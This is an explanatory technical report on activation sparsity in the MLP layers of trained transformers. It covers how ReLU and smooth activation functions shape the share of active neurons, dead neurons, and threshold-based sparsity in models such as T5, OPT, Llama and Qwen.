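# Activation sparsity in the MLP layers of trained transformers

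## MLP neurons and what counts as inactive

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. The MLP contains thousands of small units called neurons.

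In many trained transformers, most MLP neurons output zero on any given token, a pattern called activation sparsity. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured it in T5-Base, a Google language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and found that on average only about 3% of the neurons had a non-zero output. They had trained the model in the usual way, with no term in the training objective that rewards zeros.

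### A layer as a sum over neurons

The MLP turns its input vector x into an output vector of the same length:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \, \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here m is the number of neurons, typically four times the length of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In T5-Base x has 768 entries. Neuron i has two lists of weights, k_i and v_i, each as long as x, and training adjusts both. The layer first computes the dot product k_i · x: it multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of k_i and adds up the products. This gives a single number, the neuron's pre-activation, or z for short. The activation function σ, a fixed rule that training does not change, turns z into the neuron's output. Finally the layer scales v_i by that output and adds up the scaled vectors of all m neurons. (Many models also add a learned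 constant, a bias, to each pre-activation and to the final sum.)

For the input x = (1, −2), a neuron with k = (2, 0.5) has the pre-activation 2 − 1 = 1, and a neuron with k = (0.5, 1) has the pre-activation 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, the layer adds the first neuron's v to its output and adds nothing for the second.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call k_i a key and v_i a value. They interpret the key as detecting a pattern in the text so far, and the value as what the layer contributes when that pattern appears. They drew 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer language model, collected the 25 pieces of training text that gave each neuron its highest output, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in the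 first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The experiment covered only each neuron's strongest responses, so it doesn't show what the weaker non-zero ones mean.

When a neuron's output is exactly zero, a computer can also skip its v_i and get the same answer. *BitSparse* (2026) relies on this to save memory during training. It stores MLP activations in a compressed form that takes advantage of their exact zeros. In a full training run of a small language model, the final loss was 3.2780 with compression and 3.2778 without it.

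### Which activation functions give exact zeros

Whether exact zeros occur at all depends on σ. Four functions cover most transformers:

| Function | Formula | Output at z = −1 | Output at z = 2 | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 2 | For every z ≤ 0 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | 0 | 4 | For every z ≤ 0 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.16 | 1.95 | Only at z = 0 |
| SiLU, or Swish | z / (1 + e^(−z)) | −0.27 | 1.76 | Only at z = 0 |

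ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Squared ReLU squares the output of ReLU. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) found it through an automated search over transformer designs, and it was the most effective single change the search produced. Squaring changes the size of an output but never whether it is zero, so non-zeros can be counted the same way for both functions.

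GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. The output is almost z when z is large and positive, and almost zero when z is large and negative. SiLU does the same with the logistic function in place of Φ. Its lowest value is about −0.28, at z ≈ −1.28, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017). As z decreases further, the output rises towards zero without reaching it, and is still −0.03 at z = −5. Counting non-zero outputs in a GELU or SiLU layer therefore gives practically 100%, even if most of the neurons contribute very little.

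Most recent language models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input weight vectors, g_i and u_i:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \, \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The activation function σ applies only to g_i · x, and the result scales u_i · x, acting as a gate. The variants are named for their choice of σ, which is ReLU in ReGLU, GELU in GEGLU and SiLU in SwiGLU. Of these, only ReGLU routinely sets neurons to exactly zero, which happens whenever g_i · x is zero or negative. Squared ReLU is ReGLU with g_i and u_i forced to be equal, as So and colleagues point out.

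*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared these designs on T5. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons in gated layers from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the models the same size. After full training, the held-out loss (log-perplexity, where lower is better) was 1.677 for plain ReLU, 1.645 for ReGLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. Most of the gain therefore came from the gate. GELU without a gate scored 1.679, no better than ReLU, and SwiGLU's lead over ReGLU was 0.009, about as large as the variation between repeated shorter runs of the SwiGLU model. SwiGLU nevertheless became the most widely adopted gated design, according to *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

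Exact zeros largely disappeared from mainstream models because developers chose other activation functions for model quality, though the difference in quality was small on Shazeer's numbers. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) reports that these models still contain many values near zero, but counting them requires a threshold. Most of the basic findings about activation sparsity come from ReLU models because their zeros can be counted without one.

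### Why an untrained layer starts at one half

A ReLU layer has about half its neurons at zero before any training. Initialisation draws the entries of each k_i at random from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so any weight vector is as likely as its mirror image −k_i. The two give pre-activations of equal size and opposite sign. For any fixed input, then, the pre-activation is positive with probability one half, and ReLU lets half the neurons through. (Biases do not disturb this as long as they start at zero.)

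If 3,072 neurons are drawn independently and each has a ½ chance of being active, the expected number of active neurons is 1,536, with a standard deviation of √(3,072 × ½ × ½), or about 28. The share of active neurons should therefore lie between 48% and 52% on about 95% of draws, whatever the text.

Li and colleagues found that about 50% of MLP neuron outputs in T5-Base were non-zero at initialisation, and *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports the same starting figure for a squared-ReLU language model.

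*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) classes the zeros of ReLU as "inherent" sparsity, a by-product of the function's form. This explains why 50% of neurons are inactive before training, but not why the active share then falls from 50% to about 3%, since training changes only the weights and not ReLU itself.

### Three quantities that look alike

Suppose a ReLU layer has four neurons and processes five tokens. Each cell in the upper part of this table is one neuron's output on one token:

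| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Share of tokens on which the neuron is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 40% |
| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Number of neurons active | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Share of neurons active | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | |

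Each column shows how many of the four neurons are active on one token, and dividing that number by four gives the share. Each row shows the share of tokens on which one neuron is active. The active fraction of the layer is the average of the bottom row, 35%. The right-hand column has the same average because both averages count the same seven non-zero cells out of twenty.

Layers with the same active fraction can differ in how often each neuron is active. At 3%, every neuron might be active on 3% of tokens, or 3% of the neurons might be active on every token and the rest never. Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron was active in a trained T5-Base model, using 409,600 token positions. In the first MLP layer, a few neurons were active about half the time, while about 93.5% of the layer's neurons were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. Every neuron in that layer was active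 at least once, and the other layers were similar.

Neuron D in the table is a dead neuron, one that is inactive on every input tested. Whether a neuron counts as dead therefore depends on how much text is tested. The least active neuron in the T5 layer was active on about 0.001% of positions, or roughly four tokens out of 409,600, so it would very likely have appeared dead in a test on a few thousand tokens. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) tested OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta, on over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active. They concede that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to occur even in a sample of that size.

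Dead neurons also lower the active fraction. Without neuron D, 7 of the example layer's 15 cells would be active, or 47%, even though the other three neurons would be unchanged.

A wider layer can have a smaller share of active neurons than a narrower one but a larger number of them. For example, 3% of 3,072 neurons is about 92, while 2% of 12,288 is about 246. When Li and colleagues widened the MLPs of T5, the percentage of non-zero outputs fell and their number rose. The choice of measure also affects how sparse a result sounds. Geva and colleagues found that 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of their model were active, and they describe this both as hundreds of active neurons and as a majority of inactive ones.

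### What "sparsity" refers to

Published figures for activation sparsity use two opposite conventions. Li and colleagues measure "sparsity level" as the percentage of non-zero outputs, so a lower number means a sparser layer. *ProSparse* (2024) uses "sparsity" for the percentage of zeros, and reports 89.32% for its version of the language model LLaMA2-7B, or 10.68% active. By the same convention, the squared-ReLU model that began at 50% reached a sparsity of 85–98% during training, depending on the layer, which means 2–15% of outputs were active.

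*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses both an "activation ratio", the share of neurons that are active, and a "sparsity ratio", the share that are inactive. Its preferred measure treats neurons with a small but non-zero contribution as inactive, so it gives a lower activation ratio than counting only exact zeros as inactive would on the same model. Voita and colleagues call larger OPT models "more sparse" partly because they have more dead neurons, which is a different property from either ratio.

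To make such results comparable, the rest of this report uses the active fraction, which is the share of a layer's neurons with a non-zero output on a token, averaged over tokens. A layer with an active fraction of 3% is 97% sparse.

Activation sparsity differs from weight sparsity, in which some of the model's weights are zero or missing for every input. Activation sparsity leaves all weights in place and concerns which neurons are inactive on a particular token. It is emergent when it appears under ordinary training, as in T5, and imposed when a penalty, a threshold or a routing rule produces it. *ProSparse* imposes it by switching a trained model to ReLU and then training it further under a gradually increasing penalty on activity.

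Emergent sparsity raises two questions. The first is why ordinary training reduces the share of active neurons in a ReLU layer from half to a few percent, even though the objective has no term for it. The second is whether the few active neurons correspond to the sparse features that interpretability researchers look for with dictionary learning, a family of methods that break activation vectors into sums of a few learned directions. Voita and colleagues give a reason to expect some connection. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. But a neuron that is rarely active may still respond to several unrelated things.

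## How few neurons fire in trained ReLU transformers

The 3% figure for T5-Base comes from Li and colleagues, who wanted to know whether activation sparsity was peculiar to one model or common to transformers in general. They worked mainly with T5-Base and ViT-B/16, which both have 3,072 neurons in each MLP. T5-Base was trained to fill in missing stretches of text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Its 12 encoder layers process the incomplete text, and its 12 decoder layers generate the missing parts. ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, was trained to classify pictures from ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes.

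ViT normally uses GELU, so Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU to count exact zeros. Accuracy on ImageNet-21k was only slightly lower with ReLU (47.58%) than with GELU (47.78%).

In trained T5-Base, an average of 2.7% of MLP neurons were active on each token across the 24 layers, or about 83 of 3,072 per layer. The fraction varied elevenfold between layers, from 1.1% (34 neurons) to 12.0% (369 neurons). The same paper's abstract gives 3.0% for T5-Base and 6.3% (about 194 neurons) for ViT-B/16.

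*MoEfication* (2021), by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, had already described a "sparse activation phenomenon" in ReLU transformers, and Li and colleagues credit them for it. To save computation, their method divides the neurons of a trained layer into groups, called experts, and a router selects the groups to compute for each input. Skipping the other groups does little harm if their neurons would mostly have output zero anyway.

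### Checks on generality

Li and colleagues measured T5 on both training and evaluation text and found nearly the same sparsity in each layer, so the sparsity was not limited to examples the model had seen many times in training. They also found similar active fractions in ViT whether they trained it on ImageNet-21k or on ImageNet-1k, a subset with 1,000 classes and about a tenth of the images. Sparsity appeared in every layer of every T5 and ViT model they trained, with T5 ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

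They also trained BERT, an earlier Google language model, with ReLU in its MLPs. Both the 12-layer and the 24-layer version ended with active fractions below 10%. In the layers they examined in the 12-layer model, the average pre-activation started at zero and soon became negative, so ReLU output zero for most neurons.

Outside transformers, the results were less uniform. MLP-Mixer, an image model with no attention, has one set of MLPs that processes each image patch separately, as a transformer's MLPs do, and another set that mixes information between patches. The MLPs that process patches separately were about as sparse as ViT's in the first four layers and denser in most later layers. The MLPs that mix patches were not sparse at all, with more than 50% of their neurons active, which shows that ReLU and ordinary training don't guarantee a low active fraction. Li and colleagues suggest that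 these layers, with 384 neurons each, were too narrow to become sparse, but they did not test this.

ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks, had more than 10% of their outputs active in every layer. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales values just before ReLU in a ResNet but not in a transformer. When they removed it, the active fraction stayed about the same in most layers.

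The check on optimisers is the weakest of the set. Transformers are usually trained with Adam or a close relative, as T5, ViT and BERT were. These optimisers adjust the step size separately for each weight, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not. Li and colleagues could not train T5 or ViT effectively with SGD, so they compared it with Adam on ResNets. In ResNet-18, Adam gave sparser activations than SGD in some layers and nearly the same sparsity in others. Sparsity in ResNets therefore doesn't depend on Adam, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the much stronger sparsity in transformers does.

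Li and colleagues also removed the residual connection around the MLP in a single encoder layer of T5-Large. This connection normally adds the MLP's input to its output, so the MLP only has to compute a change to its input. Without it, the layer's active fraction evolved very differently during training, while the other layers were much less affected. Evaluation accuracy fell by 1.6%.

### Which layers are sparsest

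In T5 and ViT, the first few and last few layers tended to be denser than the ones in between. Other models have different profiles. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model on C4 to predict the next token. It is a small model with very wide MLPs, each with 32,768 neurons. They counted the neurons active on a single token, those active anywhere in a sequence of 512 tokens, and those active anywhere in a batch of 16 sequences, or 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first count by the third gives the last column here, the share of tokens on which a neuron is active, averaged over the neurons that the batch activates at all:

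| Layer | Active on one token | Active somewhere in a sequence | Active somewhere in a batch | Average activity of the neurons used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The active fraction, in the second column, averages 5.0% over the six layers, or about 1,640 neurons per token. The middle layers are the densest, the reverse of T5. Voita and colleagues found a third pattern in the OPT language models, where activity was rarest in the first half of the network. Many neurons there were never active, and the rest were active less often than neurons in later layers.

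The first and last layers of Wild and Anderson's model have similar active fractions, 4.1% and 3.0%, but their activity is spread differently across neurons. In the first layer, about 4,400 neurons are active on nearly a third of tokens, while the other 28,000 are inactive throughout the batch. In the last layer, almost all neurons are active at some point, but each only rarely. Among neurons that a sequence activated at least once, the median neuron was active on 13.5% of the sequence's tokens in the first layer and 0.6%, or about three tokens out of 512, in the last.

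### Dead neurons

T5's activations are sparse because nearly all its neurons are selective, each responding to a small share of the text. Li and colleagues showed this by counting how often neurons fired in a publicly released T5-Base model. In the first MLP layer, every neuron fired at least once, and 99% were active on more than 1% of tokens. About 93.5% were active on less than 10% of tokens, so at least nine in ten neurons fell between those two limits. These counts rule out unused capacity as the explanation for T5's sparsity. If 97% of the neurons in a layer never fired on any input, a much smaller layer could do the same work.

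Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in the first half of the OPT models' layers and none in the second half. The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead neurons in any layer.

In Wild and Anderson's model, 86.7% of the first layer's neurons were inactive for a whole batch. A batch of 8,192 tokens is too small to show that a neuron is dead, because the neuron might still respond to rare text. Wild and Anderson therefore tested whether the model needed such neurons. After 50,000 of a planned one million training steps, they listed every neuron that one batch had left inactive, about 30% of the total, and forced these neurons to output zero for the rest of training. The model's accuracy showed no statistically significant change, but performance collapsed when they switched off the same share of neurons at random.

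#### What turns neurons off

The usual explanation is that neurons die by accident, when an unusual batch of data changes a neuron's weights so much that its pre-activation becomes negative on every input. ReLU is flat for negative numbers, so the gradient (which determines how training adjusts each weight) is zero for that neuron's input weights, and the neuron can't recover.

Wild and Anderson give two reasons to doubt this account. First, neurons that are inactive for a whole batch can become active again, because training also changes the earlier layers, which changes the neuron's inputs. In the last layer, 12.2% of neurons were inactive in the first batch of training and active by the end. Second, the timing doesn't seem to fit. If large, unlucky updates were the cause, neurons should have become inactive fastest early on, when the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of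 each weight update) was highest. Very few became inactive in the first 8,000 steps, which included that peak, and many did soon afterwards. Wild and Anderson conclude that the dynamics of training drive neuron death, though their experiments don't identify which part of the dynamics does it.

The learning rate still affects the final number. The first layer used 37.4% of its neurons in a batch at a peak learning rate of 0.001, 24.8% at 0.002 and 13.3% at 0.003, which gave the best performance, but 19.9% at 0.005. Some of this may be variation between runs, since the first layer used 22.7% in another run that Wild and Anderson describe as using their standard setting.

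Wild and Anderson used that other run to test whether the unused neurons were simply surplus. They counted how many neurons each layer used at the end of training, then trained a new model with each layer cut to that number. Each layer of the new model used about the same share of its neurons as before. The first layer, for example, used 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons, or 18.2%. If a layer needed a fixed number of neurons, it should have used nearly all of them. The smaller model also performed substantially worse. The share of idle neurons in a layer thus seems to depend more on how training affects that layer than on how many neurons its task requires.

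#### Why T5 and OPT differ

The amount of text tested does not explain why T5 has no dead neurons and OPT has many. Testing on more text can only lower the count of dead neurons, but Voita and colleagues found far more dead neurons than Li and colleagues despite using about 50 times as many tokens.

Width is a better candidate. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as particular words and short phrases. The number of these patterns is limited, so a wide layer can have a separate neuron for many of them and still have neurons left over. Later layers handle a much larger range of meanings, which leaves no neurons unused. This would fit T5-Base, whose layers are less than a tenth as wide as those in Wild and Anderson's model. It fits less well with the retraining experiment, where more than 80% of neurons were still idle in a first layer of 7,455,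 only about two and a half times the width of T5-Base.

Architecture also matters. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, and the OPT model without dead neurons is the only one in its family that applies it after the attention and MLP blocks instead of before them. Voita and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason it has no dead neurons. It can't be the whole explanation, because T5 has none either and it normalises before its blocks.

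The learning rate could also contribute, since it affected the first layer in Wild and Anderson's experiments. The T5, OPT and six-layer models differ in width, architecture, training task and optimiser settings, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes.

The results are compatible if selective neurons and dead neurons lower the active fraction separately. Selectivity alone explains the low active fraction in T5 and in the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, where 95.6% of the neurons are in use but only 3.0% are active on a given token. In the first layer of the same model, most of the sparsity comes from dead neurons, and excluding them would raise the active fraction from 4.1% to 31%.

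### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most recent language models use smooth activation functions, but a few still use functions that produce exact zeros. Nvidia's Nemotron models use squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* includes a measurement of one of them, Nemotron-H-8B. This 2025 model has 8 billion parameters and combines attention and MLP layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running summary. *BitSparse* also covers Modded-NanoGPT, a 162-million-parameter transformer with squared ReLU. For *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer with a ReLU gate on 47 billion tokens of text and code, as a baseline for a new training method.

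| Model | Activation function | Zeros | Active fraction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 92.7% | 7.3% | *BitSparse* |
| Modded-NanoGPT | Squared ReLU | 82% | 18% | *BitSparse* |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | ReLU, in a gated MLP | 94.8% | 5.2% | Lomeli and colleagues |

So the effect has persisted in models much newer than T5, including one that does not rely on attention alone to move information between tokens. The sparsity is also steady across text. Over 256 batches, the highest active fraction in Nemotron-H-8B was 8.2%, less than one percentage point above the average.

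Each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 8,960 neurons, so an active fraction of 5.2% means about 466 are active per token. But Lomeli and colleagues found that a large fraction of the neurons had gate weight vectors close to zero, with a length less than a thousandth of the average, and they class these neurons as dead. If half the neurons were dead, for example, the active fraction among the rest would be 10.4%. A low active fraction in this model is therefore weaker evidence that neurons are selective than the same figure would be in T5.

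Lomeli and colleagues attribute these losses to ReLU's zero gradient. They report that the dead neurons disappeared when they trained the model with SiLU, which has a gradient for negative inputs, and switched to ReLU for only the last 5% of training. The zero gradient helps explain why neurons stay dead once they have stopped firing, but it doesn't answer Wild and Anderson's question of what makes them stop.

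*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent range, based on several models with ReLU or squared ReLU. Neurons were active on an average of 1.48% to 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model. This average equals the active fraction, so the densest model was about 17 times as active as the sparsest. T5-Base, at 2.7%, would be near the bottom of the range. Even the highest value is about half the active fraction of a ReLU layer before training.

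## Near-zero activations in smooth and gated models, and imposed sparsity

Models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma use SiLU or GELU in their gated MLPs, so counting zeros reveals almost nothing about their sparsity. Researchers instead set the smallest activations to zero and measure how much worse the model gets.

### Setting small activations to zero

Take a gated layer with eight neurons and an output of two numbers. On one token the neurons have these activations:

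| Neuron | Activation | Output weights v | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | (1, 0) | (2.00, 0) |
| 2 | −0.05 | (1, 1) | (−0.05, −0.05) |
| 3 | 0.10 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.10) |
| 4 | −1.00 | (0, −1) | (0, 1.00) |
| 5 | −0.20 | (1, −1) | (−0.20, 0.20) |
| 6 | 0.05 | (−1, 1) | (−0.05, 0.05) |
| 7 | −0.10 | (1, 0) | (−0.10, 0) |
| 8 | 0.50 | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) |

An activation here is the product of the gate and the second projection, so it can be large and negative, as it is for neuron 4. All eight activations are non-zero, and the contributions add up to (2.10, 1.80). A threshold of 0.15 sets every activation smaller than 0.15 in size to zero, which removes neurons 2, 3, 6 and 7. The output becomes (2.30, 1.70). The error is the difference between the two outputs, (0.20, −0.10), and its length is 8% of the length of the original output. Higher thresholds remove more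 neurons and do more damage:

| Threshold | Neurons left | Layer output | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | (2.10, 1.80) | 0% |
| 0.15 | 4 | (2.30, 1.70) | 8% |
| 0.30 | 3 | (2.50, 1.50) | 18% |
| 0.60 | 2 | (2.00, 1.00) | 29% |

A small activation is only a rough sign of a small contribution, because the contribution also depends on the neuron's output weights, which the threshold does not account for. If neuron 7 had the output weights (10, 0), its activation of −0.10 would contribute −1.00, and removing the same four neurons would cause an error of 51%.

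Later layers could correct an 8% error in one layer, or the error could grow as each layer adds its own. Researchers therefore usually test a threshold by applying it in all layers at once and checking the model's answers.

### Critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues turned this test into a single number that they could compare across models. They choose which activations to keep with a rule called top-p. For a vector h and a fraction p between 0 and 1, the rule keeps the smallest set S of entries that satisfies

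$$\sum_{i \in S} |h_i| \;\ge\; p \sum_{i} |h_i|$$

and sets the others to zero. In the example above, the sizes of the eight activations add up to 4.0. With p = 0.9, the entries kept must add up to at least 3.6. The three largest reach 3.5 and the fourth brings the total to 3.7, so the rule keeps four neurons. On another token the same p might keep two or seven.

They apply the same value of p in every layer, record the average share of zeros and the model's accuracy, and repeat this for a range of values. The critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For a model that originally scored 70%, this means an accuracy of at least 69.3%.

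On the smallest model of each family, keeping a fixed number of the largest entries gave nearly the same results as top-p, but removing every entry below a set share of the largest one did worse in some cases. A weakness of top-p is that a few enormous activations can make up most of the total. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that this explains some unusually high readings in the gates of Gemma3-27B.

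They tested 13 pretrained models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and accuracy was an average over nine tasks, mostly question answering and sentence completion. A gated MLP offers several vectors to threshold:

- the input x, before the layer does anything to it
- the up-projection, which contains u_i · x for every neuron
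- the gate, which contains σ(g_i · x) for every neuron
- the intermediate vector, which contains the products of the two and so holds the neurons' actual outputs

These are the critical sparsities for one mid-sized model from each family:

| Model | Input | Up-projection | Gate | Intermediate | Intermediate, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 43.0% | 42.0% | 42.1% | 69.5% | 78.8% |
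| Llama3.1-8B | 37.3% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.9% | 43.1% | 37.3% | 61.0% | 60.0% |

The intermediate vector tolerated the most zeros in every pretrained model, from 44% in Llama3.2-1B to 74% in Gemma3-27B, and larger models generally tolerated more. This left 26% to 56% of the neurons active. Even 26% is about as high as the active fraction of the densest ReLU model that Jo and colleagues measured. The figures are not fully comparable, because ReLU produces zeros without a threshold, and adding one could remove more neurons.

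Szatkowski and colleagues regard their values as lower bounds, since tuning the threshold for each layer might remove more activations. The values also depend heavily on the task. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps, could lose 83% of its intermediate activations on a test of physical common sense, but only 51% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

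#### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model further so that it follows requests. It raised the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector by 4 to 10 percentage points in the three larger Gemma models, and also raised it in all three Llama models. But it lowered critical sparsity in four of the six Qwen2.5 models, including a drop from 71% to 60% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the difference as consistent across the architectures they tested, which their own Qwen2.5 figures don't support. Further training can evidently raise or lower critical sparsity by ten points or more.

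The evidence on reasoning models comes from a single pair, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking version, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, was slightly more robust to sparsity than the Instruct version on grade-school mathematics, and moderate sparsity improved its score on a test of truthfulness. Its accuracy dropped faster than the Instruct version's on a test of general knowledge. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this drop to the model writing longer answers as more activations were removed, until it ran into their limit on output length. The result therefore reflects that limit as well as the model's tolerance of missing activations.

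### Why tolerance doesn't mean the neurons were off

A neuron that a threshold removes was contributing to the layer's output, unlike one that ReLU sets to zero, but the model still performed well enough without it. In the eight-neuron example, all four removed neurons were changing the output.

In 10 of the 13 pretrained models, the input vector tolerated more zeros than the gate did. The input has not passed through the layer's activation function, so its small entries can't be neurons that SiLU or GELU has nearly switched off. Something more general than the activation function must make a third or more of the input's entries dispensable.

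Part of the explanation is that even a random vector changes much less than "half" suggests when the smaller half of its entries is removed. If the entries are independent and normally distributed around zero, the smaller half contributes only about 20% of the sum of absolute values and about 7% of the sum of squares. The intermediate vector should be more uneven still, because multiplying two numbers spreads out their sizes, and a product of two small factors is tiny.

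A critical sparsity of 50% or 60% is thus evidence that the model is redundant and can do without many small contributions. It doesn't show that training made the neurons inactive on most tokens, as the drop in nonzero activations from 50% to 3% does for T5.

### Training the same model with different activation functions

A more direct way to compare ReLU with the smooth functions is to train otherwise identical models. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, did this with the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, which has plain MLPs without a gate. They trained it from scratch on 100 billion tokens with four functions from a single family:

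$$f(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

The function x · sigmoid(βx) is SiLU at β = 1, is close to GELU at β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows. In a comparison of models using these three functions and an intermediate case with β = 8, sparsity increased steadily from SiLU to ReLU, while performance stayed very similar. All four models began with the same distribution of pre-activations, but the closer the function was to ReLU, the more tightly the pre-activations gathered around zero during training. The choice of function therefore affects what the neurons learn, as well as what happens to their negative values.

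Newer comparisons on gated models find a clearer advantage for SiLU. One set comes from Lomeli and colleagues, and the other from Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), whose *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* is mainly about making sparse models run faster. Losses are comparable only within a row, because the two groups used different text and tokens:

| Model | Loss, ReLU | Loss, SiLU | Average task score, ReLU | Average task score, SiLU |
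|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, Lomeli and colleagues | 2.161 | 2.122 | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, Lomeli and colleagues | 2.043 | 1.974 | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Cetin and colleagues | 2.255 | 2.240 | 46.4% | 47.1% |

SiLU's advantage over ReLU comes almost entirely from negative pre-activations, which ReLU sets to exactly zero. Lomeli and colleagues tested this with two hybrids. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that used SiLU below zero and ReLU above it had a loss of 2.124, nearly as good as full SiLU. The opposite combination, with ReLU below zero, had a loss of 2.151.

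SiLU may outperform ReLU because its small negative outputs carry useful information, or because it trains better, since its gradient doesn't vanish below zero. Lomeli and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with "stochastic activation", which applied SiLU to each negative pre-activation with 30% probability and ReLU otherwise. They used only ReLU for the last 5% of training and afterwards. The finished model had a loss of 2.138 and an active fraction of 11.5%. It recovered more than half of the gap to SiLU while using exact zeros, which suggests that much of ReLU's disadvantage comes from training with it and not from the zeros.

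### How much sparsity is latent in a smooth model

A SiLU model's pre-activations could be mostly negative, like a sparse ReLU model's, without any of its activations being exactly zero. Replacing SiLU with ReLU sets the outputs of the neurons with negative pre-activations to exactly zero.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Lomeli and colleagues, 0.0002% of activations were zero with SiLU, and 94.8% were zero with ReLU from the start. When they trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of the steps, 79.9% were zero. The learning rate at the switch was one-sixtieth of its peak, so the weights had little chance to change much afterward. Most neurons must therefore have had negative pre-activations on most tokens before the switch.

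The last 5% of training added sparsity, so the 79.9% figure somewhat overstates how much was latent. Strongly negative pre-activations were less common in the model that kept SiLU to the end than in the one that switched. The dead neurons in the model trained with ReLU from the start also contribute to the gap between 79.9% and 94.8%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made the same replacement in two finished models and then trained each on another 30 billion tokens. Falcon 7B had used GELU, and Llama 7B had used SiLU in a gated MLP:

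| Model | Zeros before | Zeros after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1% | 94% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | 0% | 62% | 68.4% | 67.1% |

The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during this extra training, so the zeros mostly reflect how the original models worked. After the switch, the active fraction in Falcon was 6%, within the usual range for ReLU models. In Llama it was 38%, because many more of its pre-activations were above zero. The two models differ in architecture, activation function and training data, so the comparison can't show which is responsible for the difference.

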